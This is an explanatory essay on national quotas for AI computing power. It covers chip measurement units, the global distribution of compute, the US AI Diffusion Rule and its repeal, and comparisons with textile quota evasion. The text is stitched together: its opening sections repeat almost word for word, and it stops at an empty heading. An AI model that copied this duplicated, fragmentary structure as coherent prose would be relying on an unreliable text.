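# National compute quotas and the record of textile quota evasion

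## Computing power, frontier AI and trade quotas

A national compute quota limits how much AI computing power a country may import or hold. The United States published such quotas in January 2025 as part of its AI Diffusion Rule, but dropped them before they took effect. Country quotas have a much longer history in textiles and clothing. From the 1970s until the end of 2004, rich countries limited these imports separately for each supplying country, and manufacturers and traders found many ways around the limits. Whether the AI chip trade would see similar evasion depends partly on the chips themselves and partly on how quotas affect a market.

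### AI chips and training

*AI Chips*, a paper from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes AI chips as processors that are fast and efficient at AI calculations but slow and inefficient at others. The calculations AI needs are mostly multiplications and additions on large grids of numbers. Few of them depend on one another's results, so a chip can do thousands at once. The best-known AI chips are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium.

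They are expensive. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, puts the 2022 release price of Nvidia's H100 at $34,000. It also says that frontier projects need tens to hundreds of thousands of chips. (A frontier model is an AI model among the most capable of its time, trained with close to the largest amount of computation anyone is using.)

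The reason for such numbers lies in how training works. A developer runs huge quantities of text or other data through the model, measures how far its predictions miss, and nudges the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, so that they miss by less. Then the developer does it again, an enormous number of times. Each pass costs arithmetic. The total number of operations is the training compute, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations, meaning single additions or multiplications). It is the product of four terms:

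training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

The third term is included because no chip runs at its rated speed continuously. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

The H100's rated speed is up to 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, according to the *Computing Power Glossary*. In an invented but realistic example, a developer runs 100,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% of the rated speed, for a total of about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. One H100 at the same efficiency would need more than 24,000 years to do as much.

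Memory also limits how few chips a developer can use. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two trillion bytes, the entire memory of 25 H100s, and training it needs several times more. So developers spread each copy of the model over a group of chips and give each group a different batch of data. After every step, the groups combine their corrections and start again from the same parameters. Exchanging all this data requires very fast connections, so 100,000 chips scattered among a thousand owners are much less useful for training than 100,000 in one building. Developers can split a run between a few large sites, but training is then somewhat slower and takes more engineering.

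A limit on chip exports directly affects only the first two terms of the formula, since a developer with a fixed stock of chips can still run them for longer or use more of their speed. *How AI Chips Are Made*, by Grunewald and Phenicie, cites an Epoch AI analysis that attributes about 40% of the growth in training compute to larger numbers of chips, 27% to better chips and 33% to longer training. An export limit can therefore directly affect the sources of about two thirds of that growth. Training time also cannot keep increasing indefinitely, because a model that takes three years to train will probably be out of date when it is finished.

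### Two units for computing power

Chips differ so much in speed that a simple count of them is a poor measure, and two units have come into use instead.

Researchers tend to measure computing power in H100-equivalents, or H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines this as a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second, divided by the H100's and multiplied by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them make about 2.3 million H100e. The comparison uses "dense" operations, which excludes the higher speeds that manufacturers quote for calculations where the chip can skip zeros.

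US export law has its own unit, total processing performance (TPP). This is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is working on. For the H100:

TPP = 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

Multiplying by bit length stops a manufacturer from changing a chip's score just by quoting a different number format. Halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's speed, so at 8 bits the H100 does about twice as many operations on numbers half as long, and its TPP stays almost the same. The two units therefore usually agree, with one H100e equal to about 15,800 TPP. A shipment of 100,000 H100s comes to roughly 1.6 billion TPP.

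Both units come from specifications on paper and ignore memory and the links between chips, which matter a great deal for some uses, and increasingly so. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. A regulator counting TPP would have seen something like the 2.6-fold growth and missed the faster growth in capacity for running agents. For training, raw operations per second are a better guide, though still a rough one.

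### Where the chips are

TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, whoever designs them, mostly in Taiwan. This makes the chips easier to follow through trade statistics than most goods. In October 2026 Epoch AI used customs records to estimate, on its *Geopolitics of AI* page, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for the rest of the world.

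The American share seems to be rising. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news article on the same research, gives a US share of 78% for the first half of 2026. The article is second-hand and wrongly describes Epoch AI as part of the University of Washington, so the figure warrants a little caution. It also reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by count. If those chips supply 10% of the world's computing power, the average chip in China has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere. 何 attributes this to China's reliance on weaker chip models and to export rules. A quota that counted chips instead of performance would treat weaker and stronger chips as equal.

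Earlier estimates, based on lists of known computer clusters, broadly agree. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found about 75% of the performance in its dataset in the United States and 15% in China. Such lists probably miss a good deal in China. Federal Reserve (2026) staff, using Epoch AI's cluster data, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because so little about the country's computing infrastructure is public. Customs records have a different weakness, because smugglers falsify them. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's total compute at the end of 2025. Errors of this kind are far too small to reverse the American lead, but they make the figures for China, and for any country that smugglers pass through, much less certain.

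Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100e in January 2026. The 100,000-chip training run above would have occupied less than 1% of it. If the 18% share applied to that stock, all countries other than the United States and China had a little under 3 million H100e between them. These figures go out of date quickly because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. The largest sites are growing too. Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026) reports more than 60 giant data centres in operation or under construction in July 2026, with a combined capacity of about 12 million H100e. China had three of the top 60.

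None of this shows who trains frontier models. The same chips also run finished models for customers, and the company using them for either purpose may be on another continent. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use.

### Controls, licences, bans and quotas

An export control is a law that makes a seller get government permission before sending certain goods abroad. American controls can also cover a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan, if it depends on American technology, and the chip's resale from one foreign country to another. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system. Since October 2022 the United States has applied such controls to advanced AI chips bound for China. It tightened them in 2023, extended them to Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, in April 2025, and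 partly loosened them later that year.

A seller applies to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a licence, stating what it wants to ship, how much, to whom and for what purpose. BIS can approve the application, refuse it or attach conditions. A ban allows no shipments, but in American practice it often takes the legal form of a licence requirement with an announced policy of refusing every application.

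Neither of these fixes a total in advance. With case-by-case licences, the amount a country receives is the sum of the approvals. With a quota, the government chooses the total first and then shares it out, possibly by issuing licences until the total is used up. This gives buyers some certainty about how much is available, but also a reason to act before other buyers do.

A tariff, which is a tax on traded goods, adds a fixed amount to the price and leaves the quantity free to change, whereas a quota fixes the quantity and leaves the price free to change. In a market that never changed, the choice between them would hardly matter to buyers. In a hypothetical country, buyers want 100,000 chips at the world price of $30,000, and each $1,000 increase in the price reduces sales by 2,000. A quota of 60,000 chips raises the price to $50,000, the price at which buyers want exactly that many. A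 tax of $20,000 per chip produces the same price and quantity. The main difference is that the government collects the extra $20,000 per chip under the tax, while whoever holds the right to trade collects it under the quota.

If demand grows by 50,000 chips at every price, the price under the tax stays at $50,000 and sales rise to 110,000. Under the quota, sales stay at 60,000 and the price rises to $75,000.

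This crude model assumes straight-line demand and sellers who will supply any number of chips at $30,000 each, but I think two of its results would hold under more realistic assumptions.

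## Computing power, frontier AI and trade quotas

A national compute quota is a ceiling on how much AI computing power one country may import or hold. The United States published such ceilings in January 2025 as part of its AI Diffusion Rule, dropped them before they took effect, and formally rescinded them in November 2026. Country quotas have a much longer history in the textile and clothing trade. From the 1970s until the end of 2004, rich countries limited these imports separately for each supplying country, and manufacturers and traders found many ways around the limits. Whether the same would happen with AI chips depends partly on the chips themselves and partly on how a quota affects a market.

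### AI chips and training

CSET's *AI Chips*, a paper from a Georgetown University research centre, defines AI chips as processors that are fast and efficient at the calculations AI needs, but slow and inefficient at others. AI calculations are mostly multiplications and additions on large grids of numbers. Few of them depend on one another's results, so a chip can do thousands at the same time. The best-known AI chips are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium.

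They are expensive. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, puts the 2022 release price of Nvidia's H100 at $34,000, and the number of chips in a frontier project at tens to hundreds of thousands. (A frontier model is an AI model among the most capable of its time, trained with close to the largest amount of computation anyone is using.)

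The reason for such numbers lies in how training works. A developer runs huge quantities of text or other data through the model, measures how far its predictions miss, and nudges the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, so that they miss by less. Then the developer does it again, an enormous number of times. Each pass costs arithmetic. The total number of operations is the training compute, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations, meaning single additions or multiplications). It is the product of four terms:

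training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

The third term is there because no chip runs at its rated speed all the time. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

The *Computing Power Glossary* lists the H100's rated speed as up to 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. In an invented but realistic example, a developer runs 100,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% of that speed, for a total of about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A single H100 at the same efficiency would need more than 24,000 years.

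Memory, as well as time, limits how few chips a developer can use. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills the memory of 25 H100s, and training it takes several times more. So developers spread each copy of the model over a group of chips and give each group a different batch of data. After every step, the groups pool their corrections and start the next one from the same parameters. This requires very fast connections, so 100,000 chips scattered among a thousand owners are much less useful for training than 100,000 in one building. Developers can split a training run between a few large sites, but this makes it somewhat slower and takes extra engineering.

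A limit on chip exports affects the first two terms of the formula, the number of chips and their speed. It doesn't directly affect the other two, because a developer with a fixed stock of chips can still run them for longer or waste less of their speed. Grunewald and Phenicie, in *How AI Chips Are Made*, cite an estimate that attributes about 40% of the growth in training compute to larger numbers of chips, 27% to better chips and 33% to longer training. About two thirds of the growth therefore came from terms that an export limit affects. Developers also can't keep lengthening training runs indefinitely, because a model that takes three years to train will probably be out of date before the run ends.

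### Two units for computing power

Chips differ so much in speed that a simple count of them is a poor measure, and two units have come into use instead.

Researchers tend to measure computing power in H100-equivalents, or H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines this as a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second, divided by the H100's and multiplied by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them make about 2.3 million H100e. The comparison uses speeds for "dense" operations, not the higher speeds that manufacturers quote for calculations where the chip can skip zeros.

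US export law has its own unit, total processing performance (TPP). This is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is working on. For the H100:

TPP = 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

Multiplying by bit length stops a manufacturer from changing the score by quoting a different number format. Halving the precision of the arithmetic roughly doubles a chip's speed, so the H100 does about twice as many operations at 8 bits as at 16, but on numbers half as long, and its TPP is almost the same. TPP and H100e therefore usually agree, with one H100e equal to about 15,800 TPP. A shipment of 100,000 H100s comes to roughly 1.6 billion TPP.

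Both units are based on paper specifications and ignore memory and the links between chips, which matter a great deal for some uses. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew only 2.6-fold. A regulator counting TPP would have seen something close to the 2.6-fold growth and missed the faster growth in capacity for running agents. Raw operations per second are a better guide for training, though still a rough one.

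### Where the chips are

TSMC manufactures nearly all leading AI chips, whoever designs them, and does so mostly in Taiwan. This makes the chips easier to follow through trade statistics than most goods. In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records to estimate how much computing power each country had obtained. Its *Geopolitics of AI* page reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18% for the rest of the world.

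The American share seems to be rising. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何 2026), a Taiwanese news article on the same research, gives a US share of 78% for the first half of 2026. The article is second-hand and wrongly places Epoch AI under the University of Washington, so the figure deserves a little caution. It also reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by simple count. If those chips supply 10% of the computing power, the average chip in China supplies about half as much as the average chip elsewhere. 何 attributes this to China's reliance on weaker chip models and to export rules. A quota that counted chips instead of performance would treat weaker and stronger chips as equal.

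Earlier estimates, based on lists of known computer clusters, broadly agree. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found about 75% of the performance in its dataset in the United States and 15% in China. Such lists probably miss a good deal in China. Federal Reserve (2026) staff, using similar data, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because so little about the country's computing infrastructure is public. Customs records are unreliable for a different reason, because smugglers misreport what they ship. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's total compute at the end of 2025. Errors of this kind are far too small to reverse the American lead, but they make the figures for China, and for any country that smugglers pass through, much less certain.

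Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100e in January 2026. The 100,000-chip training run above would have occupied less than 1% of it. If the 18% share applied to that stock, all countries other than the United States and China together had a little under 3 million H100e.

These figures go out of date quickly because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. The largest sites are growing too. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports more than 60 giant data centres in operation or under construction in July 2026, with a combined capacity of about 12 million H100e. China had three of the top 60. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that if the trends of early 2025 continued, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would hold two million chips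 and cost $200 billion.

None of this shows who trains frontier models. The same chips can train models or run finished ones for customers, and the company using them may be on another continent. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use.

### Controls, licences, bans and quotas

An export control is a law that requires a seller to get government permission before sending certain goods abroad. American controls can also cover a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan, if it depends on American technology, and the resale of that chip from one foreign country to another. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the system. According to Epoch AI, the United States has applied such controls broadly to advanced AI chips for China since October 2022. It tightened them in 2023, extended them to Nvidia's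 H20, a chip for the Chinese market, in April 2025, and partly loosened them later that year.

A seller applies to BIS for a licence, stating what it wants to ship, how much, to whom and for what purpose. BIS can approve the application, refuse it or attach conditions. A ban permits no shipments, but in American practice it can be hard to distinguish from licensing, because a ban often takes the legal form of a licence requirement with an announced policy of refusing every application.

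Neither of these fixes a total in advance. With case-by-case licences, the amount a country receives is the sum of the approvals. With a quota, the government chooses the total first and then has to share it out, possibly by issuing licences until the total runs out. This gives buyers some certainty, since they know a set amount is available, but it also gives each of them a reason to apply before the others.

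A tariff is a tax on traded goods that adds a set amount to their price and lets the quantity adjust, whereas a quota sets the quantity and lets the price adjust. If market conditions never changed, the choice between them would hardly matter to buyers. In a hypothetical country, buyers want 100,000 chips at the world price of $30,000, and each $1,000 increase in price reduces sales by 2,000. A quota of 60,000 chips would raise the price to $50,000, the price at which buyers want exactly that many. A tariff of $20,000 per chip would produce the same price and quantity. The main difference is that the government collects the extra $20,000 per chip under a tariff, while under a quota it usually goes to whoever holds the right to trade.

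If demand grows so that buyers want 50,000 more chips at every price, sales under the tax rise to 110,000 and the price stays at $50,000. Under the quota, sales stay at 60,000 and the price rises to $75,000.

This is a crude model, with straight-line demand and sellers who will supply any number of chips at $30,000. Still, it explains why a government worried about the amount of computing power in a country would choose a quota, since a tax lets that amount rise with demand. But a quota also makes evasion more profitable as demand rises, because evaders profit from the gap between the price inside the country and the price outside. In the example, that gap stays at $20,000 under the tax but grows from $20,000 to $45,000 under the quota.

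Demand for AI chips could grow much faster than in the example. Sales of computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If demand in one country grew at that rate, a ceiling that covered half of it this year would cover only a fifth next year. Unless the government kept raising the ceiling, evading it would become increasingly profitable.

### Why look at textiles

There is no direct evidence on whether country quotas on computing power would change who trains frontier models, because the American quotas never took effect. The closest thing to a long record of compliance and evasion is the textile quota system, which operated for most of its existence under the Multi-Fibre Arrangement.

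The record of textile quotas is valuable largely because the quotas lasted long enough to show both quick and slow responses. Some responses take a few weeks, such as sewing a false label into a shirt or sending a container through a third country. Others, such as building a factory in a country with quota to spare, take years and would hardly show up under a restriction that lasted only two or three. The quotas also differed between exporting countries, which made it worthwhile to move goods, paperwork or whole factories across a border. National compute quotas would also differ between countries. Because the textile quotas ended on a known date, economists could compare trade before and after.

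Textile quotas counted the goods that importing countries wanted to limit, such as shirts. A government that wants to influence who trains frontier models has to count chips as a proxy. If a company in a country that has reached its quota can rent computing power across the border, it can train the same model it would have trained anyway, without the country exceeding its quota.

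## What a national compute quota is

A headline figure such as "50,000 chips for Malaysia" leaves most of a quota's terms undecided. It could mean 50,000 chips a year or 50,000 in total. The chips could be H100s or something nearly four times as fast. The quota could cover chips inside Malaysia or chips that Malaysian companies own anywhere in the world. A government can make the same number generous or strict by how it sets these terms.

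### Choices in designing a quota

The simplest unit is the chip, because customs officers can count chips. But buyers limited to 50,000 chips will order the fastest available. Conversions in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, imply that Nvidia's GB300 has about 3.8 times the TPP of an H100. A quota of 50,000 chips could therefore let in as much TPP as 190,000 H100s. A quota in TPP removes this incentive but takes some extra work, because someone has to establish the specifications of every chip that crosses the border.

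The ceiling can be a fixed amount or a share of a total, such as 1% of world production. A fixed amount is predictable but becomes stricter as the market grows. A share keeps pace with the market, but buyers can't know in advance how much it will allow them.

A quota can also limit the flow of chips into a country or the stock of chips already there. Suppose a country may import 50,000 H100e a year, and each chip lasts five years. Its stock will eventually settle at 250,000 H100e. If the 50,000 limit applies to the stock instead, the country can only replace chips as they fail. Customs records are enough to measure a flow when traders fill them in honestly. To measure a stock, officials also need to know which chips have broken, left the country or changed hands.

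The length of the quota period mostly affects when buyers make their purchases. Under a three-year allowance, buyers can use up the whole quota in the first month, leaving latecomers with nothing for almost three years. Annual allowances spread purchases out but create a new rush every January.

Most quotas also need exemptions, because few governments want to review every university's order for a few dozen chips. Exempt chips can do the same calculations as the others, so a country's total compute can end up well above its quota.

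Finally, a quota can count chips by where they are located or by who owns them. If a Singaporean company builds a data centre in Finland, its chips count against Finland's quota under a territorial rule and against Singapore's under an ownership rule. If a customer in a third country rents the chips over the internet, neither rule counts them against that country's quota.

### Bans, company limits and training limits

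A ban is a quota of zero, but it is easier to enforce in one respect, because any restricted chip that an inspector finds in the country is evidence of a violation. Under a quota, the inspector also has to find out whether the chip was part of the allowance.

A limit per company does not fix a national total. If each approved company may have 100,000 H100e in a country, the country's total depends on how many companies the government approves. Such a limit can stop one company from becoming very large, while a national quota allows a single company to take the whole amount.

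Limits on training runs restrict the number of operations that go into one model, not the number of chips a country has. A country with a million chips could comply by training many smaller models or by running finished ones. A country well within its chip quota could still train a very large model if one developer used most of the chips for long enough.

The American rule of January 2025 contained all four of these measures, which is one reason it is misleading to describe it as a set of country caps.

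### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the rule in the last week of the Biden administration. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips to anywhere in the world, and then set different policies for three groups of countries, which commentators call tiers. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a law firm's summary, lists the members:

- The top tier was the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based there could generally get chips for use there without applying for a licence.
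- The bottom tier was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran. BIS would normally refuse applications.
- The middle tier was everyone else, from India, Israel and Switzerland to Yemen. These countries had the quotas.

Each middle-tier country had a total allowance of 790 million TPP, or about 49,900 H100e, for 2025 to 2027. BIS would normally approve licences until the allowance ran out, and then refuse them. A government that gave Washington certain assurances about security and export controls could have its allowance as much as doubled.

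AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the rule, describes the allowance as an "installed base", meaning a stock. But BIS would count it more like a flow, adding up the TPP it had licensed for each country since the start of 2025 and ignoring everything that had arrived earlier. A country that had bought heavily in 2024 therefore began with the same allowance as one that had bought nothing. The text also did not provide for subtracting chips that failed. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents American chipmakers, complained that even a one-for-one replacement could use up part of the quota.

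Buyers in a middle-tier country had several other ways to get chips, none of which used up the country's allowance:

| Route | Limit | Counts against the country's quota? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licence | 790 million TPP per country through 2027 (about 49,900 H100e), or up to twice that with a government agreement | Yes |
| Small orders | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year (about 1,700 H100e) | No |
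| National validated end user | 5.06 billion TPP per company and country by 2027 (about 320,000 H100e) | No |
| Universal validated end user | 7% of the company's own computing power in any one middle-tier country, and 25% in all of them together | No |

The small-order exemption applied to each ultimate parent company, the company at the top of a chain of ownership, so a firm could not legally multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. Even without abuse, ten companies that each used the full exemption in 2025, 2026 and 2027 would together have imported slightly more than the country's entire quota.

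A validated end user was a company that BIS had approved in advance. Companies from the top and middle tiers could get national status, one country at a time. Their allowance rose from about 40,000 H100e in early 2025 to 100,000 at the end of 2025, 270,000 at the end of 2026 and 320,000 in 2027. The rule did treat this allowance as a true stock, because chips that broke or were sold no longer counted toward it.

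Only companies from top-tier countries could apply for universal status, which let them build in many countries under a single approval. They had to keep at least 75% of their computing power in top-tier countries, and American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. There was no fixed ceiling, so the amount a company could place elsewhere grew with its total computing power. An American company with 2 million H100e could put 140,000 of them, or 7%, in Malaysia, almost three times Malaysia's own quota. If it built another million at home, its limit in Malaysia would rise by 70,000.

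### Who the country quota limited

The quota limited only companies that the Bureau of Industry and Security had not validated, and only their purchases beyond the small-order exemption. The bureau's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* gives the example of a fictional company, ABC. Before ABC is validated, its licensed chips count against the quota of the country where it puts them. Once it becomes a national validated end user, it uses its own allowance instead of the country's. The White House fact sheet likewise described the 50,000-chip cap as applying to buyers without validated status.

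The difference could be very large. Suppose that by the end of 2027 a middle-tier country has two national validated end users, each holding the maximum it is allowed, and that one American company with 3 million H100e has placed 7% of them there. Those three companies would have 850,000 H100e in the country. All the buyers under the quota would together have 49,900, less than 6% of the total.

This was a maximum, and many countries would probably have fallen far short of it. Applicants had to meet demanding security standards and show that they did not depend on Chinese AI chips or advanced networking equipment. CSIS notes that four federal departments would review each application, and that American cloud companies already had many of the necessary compliance systems, while companies from middle-tier countries often did not. So a country's computing power would have depended largely on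 how many companies the US government was willing to validate. The country quota seems to have been mainly a way to encourage companies to seek validation.

Another part of the rule dealt most directly with frontier training. Without permission, validated companies could not use more than a set amount of computation, initially 10²⁶ operations, to train a model in a middle-tier country, or rent out computing power for a middle-tier company to do so. Models with published weights (their parameters) were exempt, and companies could run finished models for customers. A company could therefore have 300,000 H100e in Malaysia and still be unable to train a frontier model there legally.

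The quota alone would not have achieved this. At 40% of their rated speed, 49,900 H100s in one place perform 10²⁶ operations, the rule's threshold, in about two months. A middle-tier country that gave its whole quota to one developer could have reached that threshold in 2025, although it could have done little else with the chips during those two months.

### Does a fixed quota shrink as chips improve?

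CSIS argues that the quota was less generous than it looked and would become more restrictive over time, because chips keep getting faster. By its calculations, 790 million TPP covers about 50,000 H100s, but only 22,000 of the newer B200s or 13,200 GB300s. It projects that the same quota would cover about 6,400 of the chips of 2027. The Semiconductor Industry Association made a similar point about the small-order exemption, noting that the TPP of some of its members' products had almost quadrupled in two years.

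The arithmetic is right, but a country can have fewer chips without having less computing power. A buyer with 22,000 B200s can do about as many operations per second as one with 50,000 H100s, probably using less electricity and floor space. If anything, the country is slightly better off, because it needs fewer machines and fewer connections between them.

One complication partly supports CSIS. Its figures imply that a GB300 has a TPP of about 60,000, which matches the chip's speed on 4-bit numbers. Nvidia's specifications give a score of only about 40,000 on 8-bit numbers. A quota filled with GB300s would therefore supply about 33,000 H100e by Epoch AI's 8-bit measure, a third less than a quota filled with H100s. This shortfall would affect developers who needed 8-bit arithmetic, but not those who could do all their training in 4-bit.

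The size of the quota relative to everyone else's computing power falls much faster. After three years of sales growing 2.5-fold a year, the ratio of a fixed quota to annual sales is about one sixteenth of what it was at the start. The giant data centres that Liang counted in July 2026 average roughly 200,000 H100e each, four times the quota for an entire country. A country at its limit could still train any model it could have trained in 2025, but that model would be further and further behind the frontier.

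Whether a fixed quota is a flaw depends on the aim. A hospital that wants to run a diagnostic model needs a certain absolute amount of compute, which a fixed quota continues to provide. A country that wants to compete at the frontier needs an amount that grows with the frontier. CSIS reads the rule as an attempt to keep middle-tier countries at least a generation behind, and a fixed quota serves that purpose better each year. It would also have become harder to keep in place, since demand would have risen as those countries fell further behind. BIS set no allowances for the years after 2027 and planned to review the quotas annually.

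### Arguments over the rule

The Biden administration had two main worries. The first was that chips would reach China through third countries. BIS could not track every chip after it was sold, so, according to CSIS, the rule tried to reduce the surplus that smugglers could draw from and to steer large purchases towards companies that BIS could audit. The second was that the biggest data centres, and frontier training with them, would move to wherever electricity was cheap and subsidies were generous. The location limits addressed this directly. White House officials also said the quotas would give foreign buyers certainty about how much they could get.

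Several of these buyers had expected much more. CSIS names Malaysia as the country that would lose most. Its data-centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, with nearly half suited to Nvidia's most advanced chips. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including its share of the server and cooling, that half could power about 1.2 million H100s, some 24 times the quota. American cloud companies with validated status would have accounted for part of this, but Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia would probably have taken it over its 7% limit.

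Poland and the Baltic states objected for a different reason. They were NATO members and strong supporters of US security policy, but the rule put them in the same tier as countries that had no alliance with the US. (The Semiconductor Industry Association counted more than twenty NATO allies in the middle tier, but the correct number appears to be 19.) But some countries would have gained. In parts of the Middle East and Central Asia, where every advanced chip already needed a licence, the rule would have allowed small orders without one and normal approval up to the quota.

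Defenders of the rule often argued that few middle-tier countries had any chance of training frontier models anyway. CSIS replies that forbidding a country to try is very different from telling it that it is unlikely to succeed, and much more likely to make it look for suppliers outside American control. There were few such suppliers in the short term, since CSIS puts Huawei at least one or two generations behind Nvidia. The risk of countries turning to other suppliers was greater over a decade than over the three years the quotas covered.

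The Semiconductor Industry Association's objections were more practical. The strongest was probably that India and Luxembourg had the same quota. India has about 2,000 times as many people, so a quota that would severely restrict Indian buyers might never limit buyers in Luxembourg. A uniform quota is simple and spares the government from arguing with each country about its share, but it has almost no connection to need or risk.

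The association also predicted that companies would apply early and for more than they needed, partly to block competitors, and that a single large cloud company could fill a country's quota. The first prediction seems plausible for any first-come, first-served quota. BIS had anticipated some of this by requiring a purchase order with each application and generally limiting the licence to the quantity ordered, though the order could be conditional on approval. The second prediction is weaker because the largest American cloud companies were the obvious candidates for universal status, and their chips would then not have counted towards the quota.

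Another complaint was double counting. A chip may cross several borders between the factory that makes the silicon and the one that packages it, and the association warned that the chip's TPP could count against a quota at each step. Perkins Coie points out that shipments under a separate manufacturing exemption did not count. That would have solved much of the problem, but a companion rule soon limited the exemption to approved or authorised chip designers for the main kinds of data-centre chip. Countries that package chips for other designers might still have used up their quotas on chips that were only passing through.

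### How the quotas ended

The rule legally took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May. On 13 May the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. Officials called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" (Jenner & Block, *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*) and promised a simpler replacement. BIS had set up a public dashboard to track how much of each quota was left, but last updated it on 15 January, the day the rule was published.

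For the next eighteen months the quotas remained in the regulations but had no practical effect. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's auditor, notes that one version of the May announcement described the rescission as "announced" and another as "initiated". The department later explained that it had only begun the process of rescinding the rule. GAO concluded in May 2026 that the rule was still legally in effect, and that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress.

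On 26 February 2026, BIS sent the White House a final rule for review that would have replaced the Diffusion Rule, but withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS published another rule on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that this rule formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the controls on model weights, but kept the manufacturing exemption and the worldwide reach of American controls over foreign-made chips. It also added controls on remote access by Chinese companies, and new licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion. Buyers with American parent companies are largely exempt from those licence requirements. None of the five countries has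 a numerical ceiling, so the United States has gone back to deciding licence applications case by case.

### The H200 ceiling and the draft size tiers

A different kind of volume limit appeared in January 2026, when BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. The rule in the Federal Register (2026) covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, if they were already on sale in the United States. BIS reviews each application individually, and the exporter has to certify, among other things, that:

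total shipments of the product to China and Macau ≤ 50% of total shipments of the same product for use in the United States

If American customers had received a million H200s, up to 500,000 could go to China. An H200 has about the same TPP as an H100, so this would be about ten times the quota that the Diffusion Rule gave India or Poland. The comparison is a little unfair, since the formula sets only a maximum. BIS can refuse any application, and Chinese buyers may not want the chips or may not get their government's permission to buy them.

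The ceiling applies to each product separately, so AMD's MI325X has its own allowance and there is no limit on total computing power. Each ceiling rises only when Americans buy more of that chip, so it will more or less stop rising once they move on to newer models. This suits the stated aim of keeping exports from taking chips or factory capacity away from American customers. A government mainly concerned with how much computing power China has would probably have capped total TPP at a fixed number.

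The Commerce Department also considered a worldwide system based on purchase size. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* describes a 2026 draft with three levels. Shipments of up to 1,000 GB300s would get quick approval. For larger shipments, the buyer would need authorisation before applying for a licence, would have to disclose its business, and might be inspected. If one company planned to have 200,000 or more in one country, it would also have to invest in American AI infrastructure, and its government would have to give security assurances.

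Using the same conversion as before, 200,000 GB300s come to about 12 billion TPP, which is 15 times the old quota for a country and more than twice what a national validated end user could have had in 2027. The draft, as reported, required increasingly demanding licences but set no national total, so a country could have exceeded that amount if each company met the conditions. It would also have applied to the 18 allies that the Diffusion Rule left almost unrestricted. The department denied that it was bringing back the old rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous".

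### Limits by international agreement

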